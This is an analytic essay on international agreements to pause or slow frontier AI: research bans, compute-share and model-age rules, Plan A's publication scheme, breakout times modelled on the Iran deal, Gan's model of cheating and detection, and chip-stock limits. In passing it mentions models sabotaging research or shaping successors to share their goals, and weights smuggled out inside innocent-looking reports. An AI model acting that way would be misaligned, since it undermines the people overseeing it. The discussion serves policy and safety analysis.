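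American nuclear secrecy is the closest legal model for a ban on ideas. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about atomic weapons and the production of their materials secret by default, even if private researchers produced it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Violators face fines and prison terms, and a government agency decides what the law covers, as the Research Controls division would.

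The United States had a big advantage when it passed the law, because much of the important knowledge came from a secret government programme. AI researchers, by contrast, have published their basic methods for years. Nuclear weapons also need rare materials and large facilities that inspectors can look for. Even so, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired the bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states lower than it would otherwise have been, but an agreement on superintelligence might not survive a single failure.

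Cryptography is more like AI because it consists mostly of mathematics and software. Until 1996 the American government classed many encryption techniques as military goods and controlled their export. It has also issued hundreds of secrecy orders on cryptography patent applications, yet ordinary phones now have strong encryption. Governments can slow the spread of software ideas, but this is a discouraging precedent for a ban that has to hold everywhere for decades.

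The chemical and biological weapons treaties ban weapons while leaving most chemistry and biology legal. Under the chemical treaty, states have declared 97 production facilities, and inspectors have confirmed the destruction of most of them. The treaty also allows short-notice inspections that states may not refuse, but no state has ever requested one. The biological treaty has no comparable inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after signing it. The chemical treaty is the better model for AI, though a laboratory making nerve gas leaves more physical evidence than a researcher testing an algorithm.

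Scientists have sometimes limited their own research. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed to voluntary rules for combining DNA from different organisms, and ruled out some especially dangerous experiments, because they worried that they might not be able to contain the hazards. Many AI researchers have similar worries, but their employers compete for far more money than the biologists' employers did.

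Governments can also use money to steer research. In 2014 the United States paused federal funding for some experiments that make viruses more dangerous, without making the research illegal. A similar measure would do less in AI, where companies pay for most frontier work. Paying researchers to do something else may be more useful. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre gave Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work so that they wouldn't sell their skills. Paying 5,000 AI researchers $1 million a year each would cost $5 billion a year, which the governments involved could afford. MIRI mentions this option only in its commentary, but the treaty itself should include it.

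### Free speech, academic freedom and surveillance

In the United States, a ban on teaching and publishing AI methods would probably be challenged under the First Amendment. The courts have not settled how far the government can go in restricting such speech. In 1979 the government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to describe how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a challenge to controls on cryptography, an appeals court treated computer code as protected speech, but that case also ended without a binding decision. Scher notes in his talk that the "born secret" rule is still constitutionally doubtful after some seventy years.

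A government would probably face less legal risk if it banned experiments but not papers. But ideas would keep spreading to people who could test them in secret. Scher and colleagues suggest that domestic restrictions could start with publication and funding, since most researchers want to keep their jobs and obey the law. However, American courts protect publication more strongly than any other part of research.

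Universities would have trouble with the vague boundary. A lecturer would need to know which methods had become illegal to teach, and a student might have to wait for approval before publishing a thesis. The draft leaves room to restrict work on brain-inspired AI and connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, so the ban could eventually reach neuroscience. Medical researchers already submit experiments on people for ethical review. Scher thinks automation could make reviews of AI research much faster, but it is hard to predict what a piece of research will lead to, so a cautious reviewer will reject some harmless work.

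The surveillance could be severe. Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' computers, secure workplaces without personal phones, and agents who pose as recruiters for an illegal project. In the talk, he also suggests that governments could use the methods they use to stop soldiers and intelligence staff from defecting. That would restrict the movement of people who never agreed to work for the state. In the later paper, he warns that bad actors could use some of the mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

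Scher and colleagues reply that the present course endangers freedom more than a pause would. If a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, perhaps one to ten people could control the most powerful technology in the world. A pause would give societies time to prevent that. The comparison is fair if superintelligence is close and a few people could control it. Even then, a government could still use the treaty as an excuse to watch its own scientists.

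The drafters propose narrow powers, international oversight and openness about how governments use them. Courts should also have to approve searches, and each country should publish how many researchers it monitors and why. It would be sensible to start with the least intrusive methods, such as whistleblower protection and checks on code in declared data centres, because they don't require surveillance of individual researchers. These methods are weaker against a secret state project, the case in which the temptation to monitor everyone will be greatest.

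### When a tenfold method is already public

A ban is most likely to contain the tenfold discovery before it is published. If the discoverer works at a declared company, a reviewer may notice the result and stop the paper. An honest researcher who finds the method by accident can use the secure channel. But someone who opposes the treaty can post the method online, where anybody can copy it.

After a method is published, the technical body could prohibit further work on it and keep it off the approved-method list. Websites might remove the paper, and universities would have to stop teaching the method. But a state that had already downloaded the paper would still have the method, and an official ban would confirm that it was valuable.

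The ban would still have slowed other progress. If it slowed a threefold yearly improvement to a tenth of its normal speed, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would last 63 years without the discovery and 42 years with it, assuming a danger level of 10^27. With the discovery and no ban, the limit would last 4.2 years. The immediate danger is a secret project. A one-year run at the danger level would have taken about 26,000 H100s just before publication, and would take about 2,600 the day after. Inspectors would have a good chance of finding the larger cluster but might miss the smaller one.

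These long lifetimes also account for only one such discovery. Three would use up the thousandfold margin, no matter how slowly ordinary research moved. A ban that stops most researchers but misses a few brilliant ones could therefore fail much sooner than the average rate of progress suggests.

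## Limiting research resources and requiring publication

A research ban has to define which topics are illegal, and efficiency research is especially hard to define. Governments can avoid most of that problem by instead limiting the chips and AI systems that researchers use, or by making companies publish their results so that a better algorithm no longer gives its discoverer an advantage.

The most detailed rules of this kind are in *How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project published in August 2026. The group wrote them for American companies and calls them tentative, but it recommends broadly similar rules for an international agreement.

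### Minimum shares of computing capacity

Under the first rule, a frontier company must use at least 70% of its computing capacity to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. That leaves about 5% for making models more capable, including training runs, experiments and the AI systems that help with research. A company with a million H100-equivalents could use 50,000 for this work, and would keep earning money from the 700,000 that serve customers.

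The safety research has to be public because auditors, who know less about each project than the company does, would struggle to tell it apart from capabilities research. If a company used the published share to improve its models, it would do all the work and give the results to its competitors. The AI Futures Project would start with a published share of only 5%, so that little would be lost if companies used all of it for capabilities, and raise it to 25% once the rules worked. Companies could keep some code secret, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. If they had to publish that code, they might leave their newest methods out of the safety experiments, making the results less useful. Auditors could approve further redactions, but they would have to make sure that any progress in capabilities was published.

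The group modelled the effect of these shares from the point at which AI can fully automate coding. It assumed that the safety research would also advance capabilities, as much as using another 5% of computing capacity for capabilities research would. Most of the extra time comes while models are still relatively weak, but the group would prefer it later, when the risk is higher and AI systems can help more with safety research.

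The size of the slowdown depends on how much of its computing capacity a company used for research before the rules. Suppose research used half of all capacity, and the rules cut that to the equivalent of 10%. By the AI Futures Project's earlier estimate, a tenfold cut in experiment compute slows research 2.5-fold, so this fivefold cut would slow it about 1.9-fold. Once AI systems do the research, fewer chips would also mean fewer researchers, so the slowdown would be greater.

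But a percentage limit doesn't stop the number of research chips from growing. If the stock of AI chips keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, a company cut to a fifth of its research capacity would have as many research chips as before after about 16 months. A long pause would therefore need a cap on the number of chips used for research, or a percentage that falls as the stock grows. The AI Futures Project's plan to adjust the shares after capability tests could serve the same purpose if the tests are good enough.

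Auditors would have to check that the computing sold to customers actually serves them. A company could have a friendly customer generate training data or grade a model's attempts at problems, and then buy the results. It could also train on records of what its ordinary customers did. The AI Futures Project would forbid both, along with any purchase of AI-generated data. If the penalties were harsh, interviews with whistleblowers might be enough to enforce these bans, but the group prefers auditors with the same access as a trusted employee. The auditors would also need to watch for customers who use the models for their own AI research, because a rule about how chips are allocated doesn't restrict what customers ask the models to do.

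Setting the share for customers at 100% would amount to a pause, since no chips would be left for training. Even then, companies could stockpile data for later training runs, and engineers could keep making models cheaper to run. The AI Futures Project thinks the American government could order such a pause with almost no preparation. A pause between rival states would be harder. Without preparation, each country might have to switch off most of its chips until inspectors could verify what the rest were doing.

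In the tenfold case, the 50,000 chips left for capabilities could train the models that previously took 500,000. That would cancel the cut in the example as soon as the company adopted the method. The government could respond by raising the customers' share to 100%, and auditors would already be in place to enforce it. But if somebody found the method through safety research, the rule would require its publication, and a covert project could copy it.

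### Keeping the newest models out of research

The AI Futures Project's second rule limits the AI systems that help with research, rather than the chips. A model could conduct or assist AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow the feedback loop in which each model helps build a better one.

The rule restricts fast progress more than slow progress. In METR's measurements, the length of task that models can complete doubled about every four months. At that rate, a nine-month-old model can handle tasks about a fifth as long as the newest model can. If automation shortened the doubling time to one month, the older model's tasks would be about 1/500 as long. The AI Futures Project therefore expects faster progress under this rule than under the compute shares at low capability levels, and slower progress at high levels. It hopes the rule will also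 appeal to people who doubt that AI research will speed up dramatically, since it would restrict research little if they are right.

A further benefit is that people would have nine months to study a new model before it had any chance to sabotage research or shape its successor to share its own goals. Another is that the public would probably get to use each model before the company used it for research, the reverse of what happens when companies keep their best models to themselves.

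To enforce the rule, auditors would have to judge whether what a model is doing counts as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks this is doable with practice. It would like exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop them if companies abused them. Allowing safety research only on the published share of computing capacity could avoid arguments about it.

The rule also needs to define clearly when the nine months start. If a company can keep training an old model, the nine months have to restart after each round of training, or the rule will have little effect. And if the newest model is on sale, researchers at a company without auditors could use it to do the forbidden work, which a rule covering only the largest developers would not prevent.

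A tenfold discovery would make the next model much stronger, by about 15 points on the Epoch index under the conversion used earlier. The age rule would keep that model out of research for nine months, so the gain would not immediately feed into further gains. But the rule would not stop anyone from building the model, so it would come too late if the discovery put a legal training run above the danger level.

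### What Plan A would do

Plan A, from the scenario *AI 2040*, combines chip controls with mandatory publication. Daniel Kokotajlo said in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox that the plan's first principle is to buy time.

The *Executive summary* of the plan on a Substack blog describes a scenario in which the United States and China first declare their computing infrastructure, then halt all new training for about six months in 2029 while they negotiate. Training resumes under shared rules, including a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise at the same time and rate. They stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts. They use those systems to work on alignment until about 2040, when they hand some powers to AI that they believe they can trust.

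These measures depend on knowing where the chips are. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a writer who contributed to the scenario, describes much the same chip tracking as MIRI's draft and reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Companies would then run those chips in data centres that both countries monitor, using monitoring devices that would take another year or two to develop.

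The plan gets most of its progress from larger training runs and deliberately holds back algorithmic progress. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project explains that nobody can erase an algorithm from people's memories once it is discovered, and that it is hard to keep from covert projects, whereas chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and switch off.

Suppose the two governments want to allow progress equal to a hundredfold increase in training compute. A covert project with a fixed number of hidden chips gains nothing if this progress comes from chips in monitored data centres, but it may become up to a hundred times more efficient if the progress comes from published algorithms. Progress from monitored chips is therefore clearly safer if the governments are worried about cheating.

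Its drawback is that the world ends up with far more chips. According to a review of the scenario, *Plan A by AI 2040*, the plan would let the production of chips and robots grow up to fourfold a year, and the American limit would reach five billion H100-equivalents in 2032. The review quotes Tom Davidson, who compares all this computing capacity to dry tinder because, if the deal collapsed, a race to superintelligence would be much faster than if nobody had slowed down. The reviewer replies that risk depends more on how well people understand alignment when the race restarts, and that this understanding would have improved by then.

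Both effects seem real. The reply depends on governments using the extra years well, but the additional chips would exist either way. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post adds that a discovery would also matter more if regulators had held algorithms back for years. There would be more easy improvements left to find, and more chips to use them on.

### What companies would publish

The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, calls the publication rule "total research transparency". Companies would publish nearly all their AI research, including code, algorithms and experimental results. They would keep model weights, much of the training data and some training settings secret.

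To make this possible, companies would split their computing between two kinds of data centre. Inference data centres would run approved models for customers, and users could keep their conversations private. Research data centres would do all the training and record everything that happens inside them. Anyone could buy computing time there and test an unfinished model, or ask an AI system to search the records and write a report. A copy of every report would go into a public database.

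The data centre would send out only about one megabyte per second, which is meant to stop anyone from smuggling out a model's weights. *Introducing Plan A* expects that copying the weights out would take decades, but that would be true only for models of several hundred terabytes. The largest open models are about one terabyte, and someone who could use the whole connection would copy one out in less than twelve days. Preventing theft would therefore depend heavily on the public record of outgoing data, and the transparency plan warns that people can hide weights inside innocent-looking reports.

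Publishing weights would be simpler than publishing code and data, and some people would find it more useful. In the discussion below *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, one reader preferred weights because researchers have more tools for studying them. Another pointed out that people can learn less about a model's behaviour from its code when more of the training is reinforcement learning. The AI Futures Project acknowledged in reply that people would not be able to see most of the training data, though AI systems could inspect it for them. It still opposes releasing weights. Removing the safeguards from a finished model takes far less compute than training a new one from published code, so open weights would help a covert project more.

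### Why publication might slow research and expose cheating

AI companies compete largely through better algorithms. If each company had to share its algorithms immediately, it would gain much less from paying for the research. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* gives the example of models that reason in a form people can't read. Many researchers think readable reasoning helps safety, but every company has a reason to explore unreadable reasoning in case a competitor develops it first. With full publication, a company would see whether any competitor was trying this, and would have to share whatever it discovered.

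Séb Krier, a critic of the plan, objected that this would destroy the commercial incentive to develop new algorithms. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* calls that effect "a feature, not a bug".

Some incentive would remain. The company with the most chips would benefit more than its competitors from a method that works best in very large training runs, even if the method were published. Chip makers and cloud companies might also pay for research that increases demand for their products. Under Plan A, the two governments would also regulate algorithmic progress directly and ban the most dangerous lines of research.

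Publication helps with verification because many more people could check the records. Under most proposals, a company that disguises a forbidden training run has to fool a few overworked auditors. If the records were published, it would also have to fool competitors, academics and anyone with an AI system that can read code, and it couldn't predict what they would look for. Competitors are especially useful because they understand the technology and want to catch each other breaking the rules. But the records come only from declared data centres, so they wouldn't expose a state that trains a model on hidden chips.

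The AI Futures Project favours publication mainly because it worries that governments will regulate badly when the only experts with current information work for the companies being regulated. With open research, outsiders could criticise a company's safety case, and many more scientists could work on alignment with the latest models. The group admits that publication might also discourage companies from looking for embarrassing behaviour in their own models, since they couldn't hide the results.

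### The dispute over publication

A covert project could read the published research too. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* estimates how much algorithmic progress would leak under full publication and under two arrangements with more secrecy. In the first of these, researchers work inside a guarded site and auditors publish edited reports. In the second, researchers stay inside the site and can send out only finished models.

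The table applies these estimates to a five-year period in which declared research cuts the compute needed threefold each year, or 243-fold in total. It treats the leaked share as a share of progress on a logarithmic scale. Plan A aims for progress slower than threefold a year, which would reduce all three results.

| Arrangement | Estimated share that leaks | Efficiency gained by a covert project in five years |
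|---|---|---|
| Full publication | 67% | About 40-fold |
| Guarded site with edited reports | 47% | About 13-fold |
| Sealed site | 14% | About 2-fold |

The estimate for full publication is below 100% because some progress comes from large datasets that stay secret. The AI Futures Project calls the numbers very rough and notes that it has no security experts. If the numbers are roughly right, full publication gives a covert project about three times as much of the progress as edited reports do, and about twenty times as much as a sealed site. But a sealed site would be extremely hard to run, since a researcher can memorise an algorithm, and almost nobody outside could check what the people inside were doing.

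One commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post wants nearly the opposite of Plan A. Researchers would need a security clearance to learn about advanced methods, and passing them on would be a serious crime. American and Chinese officials and researchers would be permanently present in each other's laboratories. The commenter argues that AI has advanced mostly because people gave their ideas away. For example, Google published the transformer design, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it. If sharing drives progress, compulsory sharing could speed up research.

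One of the plan's authors replied that restrictions on speech are bad for the usual reasons and would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI. The author was open to a stricter rule if governments were willing to adopt it and could limit the damage. This reply answers the question of who can judge a safety case, but not the historical point.

Which effect is larger probably depends on who makes the discoveries. A company that spends billions on experiments would have less reason to do so if it had to share the results. An academic who publishes for reputation would have as much reason as before, and would gain access to the best code in the world and to computing time in the same data centres. Publication may therefore slow expensive research while helping people who make discoveries cheaply. The second group matters because Barnett's count suggests that small experiments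 produced about half of the important methods.

Another commenter pointed out a problem with secrecy. If American and Chinese officials work in each other's laboratories, both governments will learn of any extremely efficient method, and each could then use it without the other knowing. The critic of publication agreed that this would be very bad news, and put the chance of human extinction within three years at 95%. On that view, secrecy only delays the discovery and keeps it from everyone else.

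The reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040* supports publication if governments can suppress covert projects, but became less confident that they can. The plan's arguments rest on plausible guesses about how much compute a covert project would need, which seems to be the central question. Publication adds little risk if such a project needs a huge number of chips whatever its methods, but if good methods are the main thing it lacks, publication provides them.

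Disclosure also can't be undone. The AI Futures Project replies that discovery can't be undone either, so governments should prevent dangerous methods from being found at all. It adds that Plan A doesn't require full publication and could also work with edited reports. If so, it would be wiser to begin with edited reports, because the parties could publish more if the reports turned out to hide too much.

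Opposition from companies and governments may lead to the same result. The AI Futures Project expects leading companies and much of the American executive branch to dislike full publication because it would help competitors catch up. It doesn't recommend full publication by the United States alone. The group estimates the raw American lead at about four to eight months, but thinks China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because so much Chinese progress comes from copying American models and methods. Publishing those methods without a deal would shorten that time.

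In the tenfold case, full publication would probably put the method on the internet the day somebody discovered it. The two governments would at least learn of it at the same time as everyone else. They could respond by lowering the ceiling on capabilities or cutting the size of legal training runs, but they would still have to agree on a response. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's scenario, objects that the scenario has no clear procedure for settling such a dispute before the two sides start threatening each other's data centres.

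A covert project could use the method immediately. If inspectors had missed 1.5% of the world's chips, those chips could now train a model that previously required 15%. *Introducing Plan A* reports that a project on the hidden 1.5% would need more than ten years to start an intelligence explosion, but that estimate would no longer hold after many discoveries of this size. Auditors could try to withhold the method by editing the reports, although researchers who left the site would probably take it with them.

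### Limiting how often new models appear

A much milder proposal limits how often companies may release new frontier models. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, an essay on LessWrong, suggests a minimum gap between a company's releases. The gap would grow by about two weeks each time until it reached 12 or 24 weeks. The rule would apply to the first public release of any model above an agreed level of capability or compute, but not to small updates. Companies would use the extra time for safety tests and outside review.

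A company that now releases a frontier model every six weeks would wait 8 weeks before its next release, then 10, then 12. The wait would reach 24 weeks with the ninth release, after a total of 144 weeks. Without the rule, nine releases would take 54 weeks.

The essay compares this to nuclear arms treaties, which reduced arsenals in stages over several years. It argues that gradual limits would probably be easier to accept than a sudden stop, because no company gives up much at each step and all of them could speed up again if somebody cheated. Chinese companies might lose little under the rule, since they are already some months behind and a few more weeks would matter less to them.

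The proposal's main advantage is that it is easy to verify. Release dates are public, so anyone can check the time between releases without inspecting a data centre. Deciding which models count would still require some testing.

But the rule covers only what companies release, so they could keep training and use unreleased models to build better ones. If a company released a model every 24 weeks instead of every six, each one could contain four times as much progress. The public would see improvements later and in larger jumps, while development continued at nearly the same speed. The gap between what companies have and what everyone else has seen would grow, which is the opposite of what the nine-month rule is meant to achieve.

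The rule might slow progress somewhat, because companies would earn less from new models and competitors would have fewer to copy, but it would be hard to count on that. A company that discovered the tenfold method could use it in its next training run without breaking the rule. It would only have to wait up to 24 weeks before selling the resulting model, and it could keep the method secret during that time.

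## How much time a violation leaves, and limits on the chip supply

No limit on compute, capabilities or research will stop every violation. An agreement can still work if the other parties have time to detect a violation and respond before the violator reaches the forbidden capability. The parties would set limits that leave enough time for this, and tighten them when that time gets too short. The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers worked this way.

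### The year that the Iran deal bought

A country's nuclear breakout time is the time it needs to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, about 27 kilograms according to the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*. It depends on how much enriched uranium the country has, how highly enriched it is, and the number and efficiency of the centrifuges, the machines that enrich it. The Iran nuclear deal restricted all four, as JINSA (2022), an American think tank critical of the deal, points out. Iran could install at most 6,104 first-generation centrifuges and enrich uranium with 5,060 of them. It could keep at most 300 kilograms of uranium, enriched to no more than 3.67%. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2021), these limits raised the breakout time from two or three months to twelve.

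President Obama said that if Iran went for a bomb, "we'd have over a year to respond" (KCUR, 2015). JINSA thinks less than two months could be too short to detect a violation and respond effectively.

The twelve months covered only the uranium. Turning it into a weapon would take several more months or longer, according to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*. American intelligence agencies thought Iran was more likely to use secret facilities than declared ones, so the deal let inspectors visit undeclared sites. Under a pause agreement, a state could likewise take over the chips in its declared data centres or train a model on hidden chips.

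Better centrifuges would have shortened the breakout time even if Iran had kept to the deal. The Institute for Science and International Security (2016) calculated that the breakout time would fall to four months by year 13, and Obama conceded that it might be almost zero by years 13 to 15. Better algorithms would weaken a pause agreement in much the same way.

The deal collapsed before that could happen. The United States left in May 2018, and from July 2019 inspectors found Iran exceeding the limits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). By December 2020 the breakout time had fallen to three or four months. In May 2025 Iran was one step away from enough enriched uranium for ten weapons, and the United States attacked its nuclear sites the next month, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Are Iran's Nuclear and Missile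 Capabilities?* Everyone could see for years that the breakout time was shrinking. A pause agreement therefore needs a response that the parties have settled in advance and are willing to carry out.

### Where the comparison with uranium fails

In this comparison, AI chips are like centrifuges, and existing models are like uranium that is already partly enriched. Iran could dilute its uranium and inspectors could weigh what was left, but nobody can verify that a government has deleted a model. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* notes that someone with unrestricted access can easily copy the files. Methods spread even more easily than models, and RAND warns that theft or leakage of algorithmic insights could save a rival years of work.

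The danger level also changes over time, whereas a bomb needs as much uranium today as it did in 2015. A better model can speed up research on the next one, but enriched uranium doesn't make centrifuges work faster. So an estimated breakout time of a year could easily turn out to be a few months. The parties to a pause would need a larger margin than Iran's neighbours had and would need to recalculate it often.

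### Gan's model of the response window

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how long a country has to respond when its rival secretly breaks a pause. The model has a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. Their capabilities are L and B, on a scale from 0, where AI fully automates machine learning engineering, to 1, where it beats human scientists in every field. The follower's capability grows at the rate

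dB/dt = a × e^(γt) × p(B) + δ × (L − B)

The first part is the follower's own research. Here a is its speed at the start, γ is the growth rate of its research capacity, and p(B) is how much more productive research becomes as models improve. The second part is copying. Each month the follower closes a share δ of the gap by learning from the leader, 10.6% in Gan's calibration. Copying accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at first, but the closer it gets, the less there is left to copy. If research speed stayed constant and the leader stopped with a gap of G, the follower would catch up after

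ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

months. Because copying slows down, a leader that stops stays ahead for longer than its original lead. Gan fits the model to the AI Futures Project's judgement that the follower would need about twelve months to close a six-month gap.

During a pause both countries stop, so L and B don't change, but the number of chips keeps growing. Gan assumes that it doubles every six months, somewhat faster than the current growth of 3.3-fold a year, and that four times as many chips make research twice as fast. A follower that starts cheating after two years therefore does its own research four times as fast as one that cheats on the first day. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.74, although neither country has built a better model. If inspectors take ten months to discover a violation, they are in time for one that begins at the start of the pause but too late for one that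 begins after a year.

Gan then works out when both governments would choose to comply. Each government values survival, but it values controlling advanced AI more. It also considers its costs and the risk of catastrophe. With the values Gan chose, a government's payoff is 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it gets ahead secretly, 1.0 in an open race and 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances. If monitors expose a violation in time, the other country restarts its programme and both end up in an open race.

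Let w be the response window in months and m the average number of findings a month that monitoring would produce against a violator. Monitors then catch the violator in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). Complying is the better choice if

m ≥ ln[(P_b − P_r) / (P_c − P_r)] / w

where P_b is the payoff from a successful breakout, P_r from a race and P_c from cooperation. But monitoring costs each country η for every unit of m, and a government will only join if that costs no more than it gains from cooperating:

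m ≤ (P_c − P_r) / η

With Gan's payoffs, the first condition becomes m ≥ 0.383/w. Gan sets η at 27, so the second becomes m ≤ 0.0556, or at most one finding every 18 months. Both conditions can hold only if the response window, w, is at least 6.9 months.

| Month in which the violation begins | Catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed to deter it | Will both countries pay for that? |
|---|---|---|---|
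| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | No |

In the example of a three-year pause, cooperation holds until month 18.9. If the leader needs two months to restart after a finding, it holds only until month 10.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, while doubling the cost makes the agreement impossible from the start. The countries can also agree to do equal amounts of safety research and verify that too. Gan estimates that this would cut the risk of catastrophe under the agreement by about a third. Both countries would then have more to lose from cheating, so cooperation would last until month 25.5.

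These dates are illustrative and don't predict how long a treaty would last. Gan says that there is no evidence to guide the choice of values for survival and control, and these values greatly affect the result. The game uses a 40% risk of catastrophe in a race, but the scenario behind the rest of the model implies 80%. At 80%, the leader would rather wait than respond to a violation by racing, so its threat to race isn't credible at first. Cooperation then works only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

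Deterrence also requires only a 32% chance of catching a violator in time at the start of the pause, so a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. That 32% chance may deter a government that weighs gains and losses as Gan assumes, but it is poor protection if one successful violation could be disastrous. Cutting the chance of success to 10% would take 0.19 findings a month, about three and a half times what either country would pay for.

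Gan treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, though in the model the leader would still reach the top of the scale first after restarting. For a pause on superintelligence, the time a violator needs to reach the danger level matters more than the time it needs to match a rival's existing models, and could be much longer. In the model, the leader also has a big advantage in computing. If a follower six months behind had as many chips as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and at Gan's monitoring cost the agreement could never start.

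### Growing chip stocks and better algorithms

Gan's main case assumes that nobody discovers better methods during the pause, so only chips shorten the response window. The table adds better methods by putting other growth rates into Gan's equation. It assumes that a threefold improvement in algorithms helps the follower's research as much as tripling its chips would. The catch-up times and the end date in the first row are Gan's, except for the tenfold case.

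| What changes during the pause | Catch-up time at the start | At month 12 | At month 24 | Cooperation holds until | At month 12, just after a tenfold discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips grow fourfold a year | 12.0 | 8.6 | 5.7 | Month 18.9 | 4.2 |
| Algorithms improve threefold a year | 12.5 | 9.6 | 7.1 | Month 25 | 4.8 |
| Both | 10.4 | 5.7 | 2.5 | Month 9 | 2.6 |
| Neither | 15 | 15 | 15 | No fixed end | 7.7 |

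The last row starts at 15 months instead of 12 because the follower's chip stock also stays fixed while it catches up. By itself, freezing the chip stock would add only about six months to Gan's 18.9, since better algorithms keep shortening the window. But a freeze would also slow research on algorithms. If it halved the speed of algorithmic progress, cooperation could last until about month 54 in a pause long enough for that to matter.

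The tenfold discovery cuts the window roughly in half. If the chip stock is growing, the follower could catch up in 4.2 months, well below the 6.9 months required for cooperation, so the agreement stops being self-enforcing on the day the discovery is published. With a frozen stock and no other progress, 7.7 months remain, so the agreement survives only if the leader can restart in less than a month. Such discoveries may be rare, according to one reply in the discussion of *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, but the parties would still need an emergency response ready because they would have no time to negotiate one.

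### Freezing and reducing the chip stock

For a dash to the danger level, a lower bound on the breakout time is

D / (N × s)

where D is the danger level in FLOP, N the number of chips and s the speed of each. The bound leaves out any research the violator has to do before the training run. The table uses an illustrative danger level of 10^27 FLOP and a speed of 10^15 FLOP per second.

| H100s that a country keeps | Time for the run | After a tenfold discovery |
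|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 12 days | 1 day |
| 100,000 | 4 months | 12 days |
| 32,000 | 1 year | 5 weeks |
| 10,000 | 3.2 years | 4 months |

**Freezing production** keeps these times from getting shorter. If the stock kept growing 3.3-fold a year, a country with a million H100s would have about eleven million after two years and could do the run in about a day. Chips also wear out, so without replacements the stock would slowly shrink. A freeze is the easiest supply limit to carry out because so few companies are involved. *Introducing Plan A*, which proposes putting the supply of new chips under joint American and Chinese control, calls this part easy.

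But a freeze alone comes too late to leave a year for a response. The H100s that Nvidia shipped in 2024 alone, perhaps two million, could do the run in about six days. Inspectors could notice almost immediately if a state took over its declared data centres, but the other parties could hardly agree on a response in six days.

**Reducing the stock** is the only one of these measures that directly lengthens the time a violator would need. To make that time a year, as under the Iran deal, each country could keep about 32,000 H100s in working order. If algorithms then improved threefold a year, that number would have to fall to about 10,700 after one year and 3,600 after two. States could destroy the remaining chips or store them under seals that take a long time to remove, though destruction is safer because a government can break seals.

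A smaller chip stock also slows research. The AI Futures Project estimates that with 90% fewer chips for experiments, algorithms would improve about 1.6-fold a year instead of threefold. In Gan's equation, a follower that loses 90% of its chips needs about 24 months to catch up, compared with 15 months if its stock is only frozen. The tenfold discovery would offset the loss of chips and bring the time back to 15 months.

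Limits on chips help less while the follower can copy the leader. In Gan's model, cutting the follower's own research speed by 25%, which would require removing about 44% of its chips, lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. Halving the rate at which it copies lengthens the catch-up time to 14.9 months. Protecting existing models and methods from theft is therefore a useful addition to a chip limit.

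**Dismantling advanced chip production** would mean taking apart the most advanced factories and the machines that make their chips. A state that wanted to rebuild its stock would first have to rebuild the industry, which would probably take years. But dismantling would not slow a violator that already had enough chips, so the parties would have to reduce the stock as well. It would also hurt makers of phones and ordinary computers, and the United States and China would be asking Taiwan and the Netherlands, where TSMC and ASML are based, to bear much of the loss.

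A covert project gains more from its hidden chips when everyone else has few. Suppose a government hides 100,000 H100s. If the rest of the world has 20 million, the project has about 0.5% of the total and is far weaker than the legal developers. If the rest of the world has cut its stock to 100,000, the project is as strong as all the legal developers combined. Its rivals would also be less able to respond. In Gan's model, a country deters cheating by threatening to restart its own programme, but a country that has dismantled its factories might need years to do so.

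If the parties worry mainly about a rival getting ahead, the right measure is the hidden project's share of the world's chips. Deep cuts to the legal chip supply would raise that share and could make an agreement less stable. If they worry about anyone building a superintelligence, the hidden project's absolute number of chips matters more. With 100,000 hidden H100s, a run of 10^27 FLOP takes about four months however many chips other countries have. Fewer legal chips would still help in that case, because less algorithmic progress would leak to the hidden project.

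The parties could keep a reserve of chips under joint guard, so that each would have some capacity to respond to a violation. This would make the threat to restart more believable. But a state could seize the part of the reserve on its own territory and add it to its permitted stock, which would shorten the time it needs for a dash and leave the other parties less time to respond.

### What happens when a pause ends

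Chips and methods that accumulate during a pause could produce a sudden jump in capabilities afterwards. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* calls this potential for a jump an overhang and compares two simple possibilities. Progress might quickly catch up to where it would have been without the pause, or it might resume at the old rate from where it stopped. It predicts an outcome between the two but doesn't estimate where.

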